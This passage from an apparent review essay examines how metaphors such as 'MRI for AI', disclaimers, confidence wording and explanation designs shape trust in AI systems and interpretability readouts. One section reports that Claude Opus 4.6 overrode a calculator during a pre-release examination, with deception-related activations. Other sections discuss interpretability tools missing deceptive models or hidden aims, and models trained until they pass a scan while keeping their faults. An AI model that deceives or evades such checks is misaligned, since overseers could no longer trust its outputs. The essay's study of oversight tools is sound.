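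The content of an explanation may not matter much for trust. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. One had 1,005 participants and tested explanations that told people how to get the outcome they wanted. The researchers conclude that explaining a recommendation "in any form" strengthens trust, perhaps because citizens see the government making an effort.

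If so, much of this trust fails Jacovi and colleagues' test, because a government could put the same effort into explaining a bad algorithm. The effort is still some evidence that an algorithm is good, since an authority with something to hide might prefer to explain nothing, but it is weaker evidence once the law requires every authority to explain its algorithms. Officials should therefore be careful about treating a rise in public trust as a sign that an algorithm works.

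### Can one word change a policy?

The best-known evidence that metaphors affect policy preferences concerns crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of the "virus" group. The rest favored social reform. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics.

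A later experiment in the same paper changed only one word and found a similar gap. When the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, it had no effect on which issue people wanted to investigate. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, by the same researchers, found that the metaphors influenced even people who could not remember them.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the work on crime metaphors with a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. In the two experiments where they also asked for people's preferences beforehand, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read.

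Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people's view of one of the five policy options, neighborhood watch programs, had changed. In 2011, people rated these programs as closer to enforcement (59 on a scale from 0 to 100), but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform (37). After reclassifying that option, the researchers found a small effect in the combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and a new one of their own. They then ran another experiment in which 521 people chose between police patrols and education reform.

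| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, vivid wording | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 71% | 54% |
| 2014, five policies, combined data reclassified | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| 2014, two policies | 61.0% | 53.4% |

The reply supports the original finding less than it seems to. A simple comparison of the two groups in the combined data gives a p-value of about 0.16. The published figure of 0.041 applies only to women and comes from a model that allowed the metaphor's effect to differ by sex. In the two-policy experiment, the published p-value of 0.039 comes from testing whether people chose the policy matching their metaphor more than half the time. Comparing the groups directly gives about 0.08, if the groups were similar in size.

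FORRT's entry on *Metaphors We Think With* does record a successful replication in German by Christmann and Göhring (2016). The effect may therefore be real, but it is probably much smaller than the first experiments suggested. In the two-policy experiment, the metaphor made a difference of 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. None of the participants was responsible for a policy, and nobody measured their confidence. These experiments give little reason to think that the words "brain scan" alone would change a legislator's vote.

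### Metaphors that suggest a law

A metaphor can affect policy by suggesting which existing rules apply, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion in a survey. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI, including "black box", "brain" and "mind". Calling an AI system a "product", for example, suggests that product safety law will cover it, although that law may not address risks that arise during development. In copyright lawsuits, plaintiffs have called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training data. Critics have replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes measurements, a comparison that could place its training outside copyright law or make it fair use.

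Maas is cautious about how much influence he attributes to metaphors. He points out that in the 2011 experiment, most people who read about crime as a "virus" still chose enforcement. His legal examples are cases rather than experiments, so they can't show how a court or legislature would have acted given a different comparison. They do show what to look for in a metaphor about interpretability. For example, "brain scan" suggests a routine test that a regulator could require before release, as a hospital might require a scan before surgery.

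The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) warned policymakers that the term "AI" can refer to almost anything from "thermostats to 'terminators'", and that using one word for such different systems can make disagreements look larger than they are.

### What Amodei's essay promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares interpretability to medical scanning throughout *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay that includes advice to governments. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in its safeguards. He states most of the important limits himself, but not always next to the claims they apply to.

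| What Amodei writes | How he qualifies it | What a hurried reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can "trace" a model's thinking through circuits, or groups of connected features | They have found only a small number by hand and expect millions | Anthropic can follow any thought its model has |
| They found over 30 million features in one model | Even a small model may have a billion or more concepts | They have identified most of what the model represents |
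| Interpretability could become a true "MRI for AI" | He expects this to take 5 to 10 years | The scan already exists |
| Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | This is a goal | A model that passes in 2027 will be safe |
| Developers could scan a model, treat it and scan it again | A footnote warns against using the results too often to guide training | Developers should retrain a model until its scan is clean |

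Anthropic's 2027 goal is to find "most" faults, so a tool could meet it and still give false reassurance. The hypothetical tool described earlier would meet the goal because it found 60 percent of faults, but a clean result from it still left a 4.5 percent risk of a hidden fault.

Amodei's footnote about training matters most for anyone drafting a law. A hospital can repeat an MRI without making the next one less accurate, because a tumor doesn't change in response to being scanned. Amodei warns that training a model directly on an interpretability tool's output destroys the tool's value as an independent check, and that repeatedly using the results to decide what to change gradually weakens it. He recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam that students should not practice on. A legislator who knew only the MRI comparison could reasonably propose that companies keep scanning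 and correcting a model until it passes. That rule might produce models that pass the scan but still have the faults it was meant to detect.

Amodei opposes requiring companies to carry out such scans for now, because the practice is so undeveloped that it is unclear what a law should specify. He suggests requiring companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he heads a company that a stricter law would bind. He also writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. Still, his reason for not requiring scans fits the evidence on how often current tools fail.

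Policymakers may also encounter the MRI comparison in other sources, without Amodei's caveats. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool as "fMRI-like", after the scans neuroscientists use to study which brain regions are involved in different tasks. Anthropic's plain-language *Interpretability info sheet* also compares the company's methods to MRI and EEG, though it adds that looking inside a model does not immediately make the model understandable. These comparisons describe existing research tools, whereas Amodei's MRI is a diagnostic test he hopes will exist later. Someone who reads about both could easily conclude that companies can already diagnose their models.

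Documents about research priorities use more careful verbs. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), interpretability techniques "aim to provide" evidence that a system is trustworthy, and might help researchers find representations of harmful concepts such as deception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that methods that only find correlations, such as probes, give little confidence in their conclusions, while deciding whether to release a model requires a lot. A legislator who hears that a company "scanned" its model can't tell whether it used a method of this kind.

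### Findings about a particular model

Developers also examine particular models before releasing them, and an official may give their findings more weight than an essay about the future. In one such examination, Claude Opus 4.6 overrode a calculator. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone.

A short summary of this case could mislead in two ways. "Anthropic found deception inside its model" makes the model sound more dangerous than the researchers thought it was. "Anthropic can see when its model is being deceptive" makes the tool sound much better than it is. The second summary is more likely to falsely reassure officials, because it encourages them to treat the absence of such findings as good news, even though one detected case doesn't show how many others the tool missed.

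### The case for plain accounts

Officials have to make decisions about AI whether or not they understand activations. If developers explained their methods only in technical papers, most legislators would have to depend on specialists, many of whom work for the companies the legislators want to regulate.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that, in policy, researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps regulators and safety teams govern AI, not by how much insight it gives "a handful of researchers staring at neuron visualizations". It says findings should support tools such as risk audits and licensing, cost less than blunt measures like pausing a release, and make sense to non-experts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly suggests that policy-focused auditors could use interactive tools to look for rare but serious errors that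 ordinary testing might miss. Neither argument is evidence that officials would judge models better with such tools, but both give good reasons to test this.

Officials may understand a finding and still expect too much from it. Among other uses for interpretability, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes "verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms". This would be very valuable to a regulator and is easy to understand, but it requires a method that rarely misses such mechanisms, and current tools miss them too often.

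A plain account can include that limit. "Our tool found no sign of deception, but it missed four of the ten deceptive models we tested it on" is no harder to read than "our scan found no deception". A legislator who reads the first version can see what to ask next, such as how the company made the ten models deceptive and whether it had trained the new model on the tool's results.

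## Which presentation choices improve calibration?

A company that publishes a readout showing no faults can also state how often its tool misses one. Researchers have tested several additions of this kind to see whether they help people trust an AI system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Most of the evidence is indirect because participants usually saw a system's answer with extra information beside it, and that information came from the model's internals in only a few experiments.

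### Stating limits

In their melanoma study, Ventura and colleagues varied what their 418 participants learned before they started. One group saw no examples of the system's predictions. Three groups each saw two examples (both confident, both unconfident, or one of each). A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

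People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). The examples, rather than the warning, may account for the difference, because people who saw one example of each kind without the warning trusted the system about as much. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether the warning helped anyone identify a mistake.

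Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they were told. Each person judged one of five sets of 15 cases. The set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, and the introductory information added only 3 percent. However, the researchers mostly measured calibration against the system's performance on the same set. If everyone reported 70 percent trust, the error would be zero where the system was 70 percent accurate and 20 points where it was 50 percent accurate, even if nobody had noticed a difference. When the researchers analyzed trust itself, the set accounted for 6.4 percent of the variation and the introductory information for another 5.4 percent. Participants also did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

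The study showed participants a readout of the network's internals, a "reliability score" beside each prediction. The researchers calculated this score by comparing how the network's layers processed the image with how they processed similar training images. Every participant saw the score, so its effect is unknown.

### Explaining where a model tends to err

People can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers to doubt. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to give more specific guidance in *Beyond Predictions*. They trained a model to use details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Then they trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict when the first model would be wrong. The tree placed each person in a group of similar people, and the researchers calculated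 how often the first model was right about that group.

In the experiment, 272 Americans judged 40 individuals and learned after each decision whether they were right. The model judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with the statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
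| Prediction, with the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Following every prediction (for comparison) | 80.0% |

Only people who saw the model's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did measurably better than those without AI. On average, they also did slightly better than the AI itself, which is uncommon in this research.

Showing the AI's overall accuracy mainly made people more willing to follow it. Compared with showing only the prediction, it raised the odds of following a correct prediction by 32 percent and an incorrect one by 33 percent, though the second increase could be chance. Showing its accuracy for similar people more than doubled the odds of following a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the effect depended on the figure. The researchers had chosen the eight wrong predictions so that the figure was low enough to be a useful warning (below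 80 percent) for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The low figures cut the odds of following the AI by 45 percent, and the high ones raised them by 88 percent.

People therefore paid attention to the figure but could not tell when it was misleading. Adding an error rate to a readout would help readers only if the rate applied to the case they are judging.

The experiment did not test whether people benefit from learning why a model errs. Behzad and colleagues considered showing participants the tree but decided that its 517 nodes would overwhelm them. They suggest that showing the model's accuracy for similar people produced slightly better calibration than showing the model's confidence. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to wrong predictions. People who saw the model's confidence also made slightly more correct decisions, so this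 simpler number may be just as good.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A chatbot could also express its confidence in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first measured how sure three older models were of their answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

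In the first experiments, 122 people read the models' default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They tended to overestimate it, especially on the multiple-choice questions. Another 179 people read explanations that the models had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. These came in three lengths, the shortest being a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

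People's confidence varied with the wording of the explanation and rose with its length, but longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A company that expands a one-line readout into a paragraph might therefore make it more convincing without helping readers judge it.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching each explanation's wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65 percent or lower and "sure" explanations when it was above 75 percent. The table shows the calibration error and AUC, a measure of discrimination. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

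| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, people with default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Calibration error, the model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| AUC, people with default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| AUC, the model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

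Matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models. This is encouraging for readouts because the wording expressed a number from the last step of the model's computation as a plain phrase, and people understood the phrase well enough to use it.

However, nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over every pair of cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, still better than with default wording.

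Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make their choices more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know the correct one. Matched wording should be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

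Wording that perfectly matches a model's confidence is still only as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one way of measuring confidence, across 30 combinations of model and task. It also describes a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent by withholding its least certain answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Confidence in an answer also does little to help an auditor find out whether a model has a hidden aim.

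### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. They tested three designs meant to interrupt this habit. The 199 participants were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Some made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately or had no AI.

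The three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) says that the designs also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions.

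Answering first does not prevent people from abandoning a correct answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. The published counts show what happened when people and the AI began with different results:

- When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the person changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46 percent).
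- When the person was wrong and the AI was right, the person changed to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42 percent).

People were about as likely to abandon a correct answer as to fix a wrong one. Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show whether people would have done even worse if they had seen it immediately.

The participants then saw the AI's answer again with one of six kinds of support. Accuracy improved measurably for those who saw the AI's confidence, but not for those who estimated their own confidence and the AI's, or those who received questions meant to make them reflect. People also rated both of these as harder and less useful than a plain explanation. But only 18 people used each kind of support, so the study could have missed real benefits. It is also unclear which kind lowered trust, because the paper's text reports the significant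 fall for the reflective questions, while its table reports it for a chart of past performance.

In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, having readers explain something themselves roughly halved the extra appeal of empty jargon. This requires a similar effort from readers. A company could ask it of auditors, but members of the public can close the page instead.

### Less reliance without better judgment

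Adding something to AI advice can reduce overreliance simply by making people less willing to follow any advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such additions on 400 Americans. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time on the logic questions, and answered again.

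One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the advice on the logic questions switched to it, along with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

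| Advice | Switched to correct advice (H) | Switched to incorrect advice (F) | Discrimination, d′ | Leaning, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

All three additions reduced the share of incorrect advice that people followed. People who saw highlights or implied answers also followed less of the correct advice, though that decrease could be due to chance. Highlights mostly made people more reluctant to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Bo and colleagues conclude that such additions generally do not help people rely on AI more appropriately.

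The disclaimer was an exception, raising the ratio of H to F from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Perhaps it led people to reread the question. But the researchers tested this ratio 12 times across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance, so one result of this size would not be very surprising even if none of the additions worked. The disclaimer did not measurably improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

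The highlights are the closest of the three to a readout because they came from the model's final probabilities. But they are easy to misunderstand. A model may give a word a low probability because it could have phrased the sentence in several ways, even if it is confident about the fact. Participants learned which color meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had measured uncertainty. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

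When advice about the jars only implied an answer, people had to finish the calculation themselves. Relative to their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw ordinary advice. Many seem to have ignored it, since the share who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 percent.

On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice (p = 0.02). Asking users whether an addition made them more confident would therefore be a bad way to choose which additions to use.

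### Making answers cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice. Checking an AI's answer takes effort, so people check only when it seems worthwhile. A simplified version of the argument is that a person checks when

q × L > k

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and k is the cost of checking. If someone thinks an AI is wrong one time in ten and a mistake would cost them $5, it makes sense to spend up to 50 cents' worth of effort on checking. An explanation that takes as long to check as the original problem takes to solve will not change their decision.

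The researchers tested this idea in five experiments, in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving a harder maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when people could earn more money for a correct answer. These results suggest that some earlier explanations failed because they did not make the AI's answers much easier to check.

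*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A maze is unusual because anyone can follow a route and see whether it reaches the exit. The need for verification may also explain why links to sources worked better than written reasons in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

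But people may not check an AI system's output even when they have the evidence to do so. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an AI system's suitability score for each. The researchers had made three of the scores 40 percent too low. People who saw explanations stayed closer to these wrong scores than people who did not, although the researchers had expected explanations to help people notice that the scores did not fit the CVs. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. An explanation that makes a score seem reasonable may give people less reason to look at the CV.

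Most readouts are more like the suitability scores than the mazes. A user can check whether TalkTuner has guessed their age correctly, but not whether a low "deception" score is accurate. For a rare fault, q is also very small, so a user may reasonably decide not to check even though a failure would be serious. Auditors then have to do the checking, and a company could make this easier by letting them run its tool on models in which the auditors have planted faults.

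### The choices compared

The table also includes choices from earlier sections. Where researchers did not measure trust, the second column gives the closest measure they used, such as how often people followed the AI. "Moderate" evidence comes from at least one fairly large experiment that measured the effect directly. "Weak" evidence comes from small samples, results that did not hold across tasks, or comparisons with a serious flaw. No choice has strong evidence, which would require similar results on several kinds of task.

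| Choice | Effect on trust | Effect on discrimination or decisions | Evidence | Tested on readouts of internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a specific weakness | Higher than with no examples, but not measurably higher than with examples alone | Not measured | Weak | No, since everyone saw the same readout |
| General disclaimer | People found the advice less helpful | Better on logic questions, no clear change on estimates | Weak | No |
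| Overall accuracy figure | People followed the AI more often | No clear improvement | Moderate | No |
| Accuracy on similar cases | People followed the AI more often | Better with informative figures, worse with misleading ones | Moderate | No |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Rose and fell with the wording | Better at telling right answers from wrong, but no better at answering | Moderate, though simulated | Partly, through the model's final probabilities |
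| Highlighting uncertain words | People found the advice less accurate | No clear improvement | Moderate | Partly, through the model's final probabilities |
| Making people think first | Lower for the most effective designs | Less overreliance, but less use of correct advice too | Moderate | No |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Not measured | Less overreliance on difficult tasks | Moderate, but only on mazes | No |
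| Links to sources | People agreed more with correct answers and less with wrong ones | Better | Moderate | No |
| Arguments for and against an answer | No change in how many answers people accepted overall | Possibly better | Weak | No |
| Having readers explain it themselves | Empty jargon added less to satisfaction | Not measured for AI | Moderate, but only on science topics | No |
| Describing the model as a machine | No clear change | People accepted fewer contradictory answers, but did not clearly catch more errors | Moderate | No |
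| Comparing accuracy to something familiar | No clear change | Fewer correct decisions | Moderate | No |
| Live display of trait scores | No measurable rise | Ratings closer to the scores, which may not match behavior | Weak | Yes |
| Dashboard that users can change | Often fell when users found stereotypes | Not measured | Weak | Yes |
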